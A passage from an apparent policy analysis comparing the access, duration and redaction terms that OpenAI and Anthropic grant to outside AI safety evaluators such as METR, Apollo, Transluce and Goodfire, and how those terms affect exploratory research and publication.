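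|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with METR and Redwood | Two people, three weeks in July and August | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, with redactions by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, with METR | Six people, from October | Tools like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No approval needed; redactions only in set categories |
| OpenAI, with Apollo | Six people, four months | Code, data, training results and unfinished versions of agreed models | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
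| OpenAI, with METR | Not clear | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Not clear |
| OpenAI, with Transluce | Six weeks | Selected models, safety tests and their results | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI, with Goodfire | Not clear | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Only Goodfire's agreement explicitly covers interpretability. It may be the first time outsiders have used white-box methods on an unreleased frontier model with the developer's consent. But Goodfire will work mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, helping them find and correct faults in training. Thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work could still show how quickly an outside team can explore a closed model's internals, though it would be less informative about independent oversight.

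### What happens between experiments

METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to a rule designed for exploration. Within the chosen training run, METR would set its own priorities and repeat searches, analyses and experiments as it saw fit. METR doesn't need a new approval for each question because OpenAI has approved a body of material and a way of working. The English heart team, by contrast, needed amendments even for small additions to its data.

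OpenAI acknowledges that the work is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. If METR found a clue that led to another training run, it would presumably have to negotiate before following it. As of November, METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo faces similar limits. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo can suggest which employees to question, but OpenAI chooses them. OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because it would make OpenAI look bad. These rules allow fast work on the agreed questions but could delay new ones.

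Some testimony suggests that such negotiations take effort. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements to their access. He couldn't see why they had to, since Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. Balesni has reason to be critical of OpenAI, and he doesn't say how long the negotiations took. But his account matches the published terms, which leave a lot for the two sides to agree on.

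Anthropic's terms are broader but leave a gap for interpretability research. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR does not see model architecture by default, because its staff may also work with other companies. If there is a strong reason to share such details, Anthropic will generally try to do so after an internal check. A researcher who wants to steer a particular layer needs to know at least how the layers fit together, so following up a surprising result could require that check. METR's task is to assess risk, and it may not often need this information to do so.

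Isolation can slow an embedded team too. METR's people at Anthropic can't share what they see, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Users of the American research data centres have the same difficulty with outside co-authors. Anthropic reduces the problem by encouraging its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague. This gives the evaluators plenty of expert advice, but most of it comes from the company they are assessing.

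The table below shows why it matters that these evaluators can see results without prior review. It uses the same assumptions as the calculation for the EU's 20 days. The last column describes what would have happened if these evaluators had been forced to wait five days for each result, which none of them were.

| Evaluation | Working days | Complete rounds with a five-day review of each result |
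|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Fewer than 5 | 0 |
| Hugging Face investigation | 6 | 1 |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | 16 | 3 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 30 | 5 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | About 87 | About 17 |

Even Apollo's four months, more than four times the minimum in the Code, would allow fewer than the hypothetical project's 30 rounds. The two people who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring could hardly have written their 61-page internal report from three results.

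Embedding evaluators doesn't remove the wait before work starts. Anthropic's announcement came about 24 working days after the September pledge, and OpenAI's about 46. ONS takes a median of 50 working days to approve an application. The comparison is rough because the companies were setting up whole programmes, and Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year.

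### Who decides what becomes public

Developers keep some control over the findings even when they don't interfere with the exploratory work. METR and Redwood published their summary of the monitoring review on 22 October, 72 days after the work had ended. That period included writing the report and may have included time for OpenAI to fix what the evaluators found, so it doesn't show how long OpenAI's review took. The public had to wait for the summary, but the delay didn't slow the research, because the evaluators had finished their experiments and OpenAI had the full report.

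The publication terms have become less restrictive since the summer, when OpenAI could redact sensitive information and METR and Redwood couldn't disclose those redactions independently. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. At Anthropic, METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covered.

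An AI developer that reviews an evaluator's outputs is reviewing findings about itself, whereas an output checker at a statistics service such as OpenSAFELY usually has no stake in the findings. The developer may have good security reasons for a redaction, but readers can't judge those reasons without seeing what it removed. Evaluators therefore benefit more from the right to describe a redaction, and to say when it weakens a conclusion, than from a faster review.

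Critics consider OpenAI's programme a retreat from Altman's promise. NPR describes it as much more restrictive than he had suggested. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessment teams. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though he thinks the evaluators are well chosen and the work is worth doing. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and expects more.

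In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a concern that limited access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The report may just restate the November terms, because Apollo had not announced a starting date. No assessment under either company's September pledge appears to have been published by then. The terms show what evaluators may do between experiments, but there is no record yet of how many experiments they ran or how long they waited.
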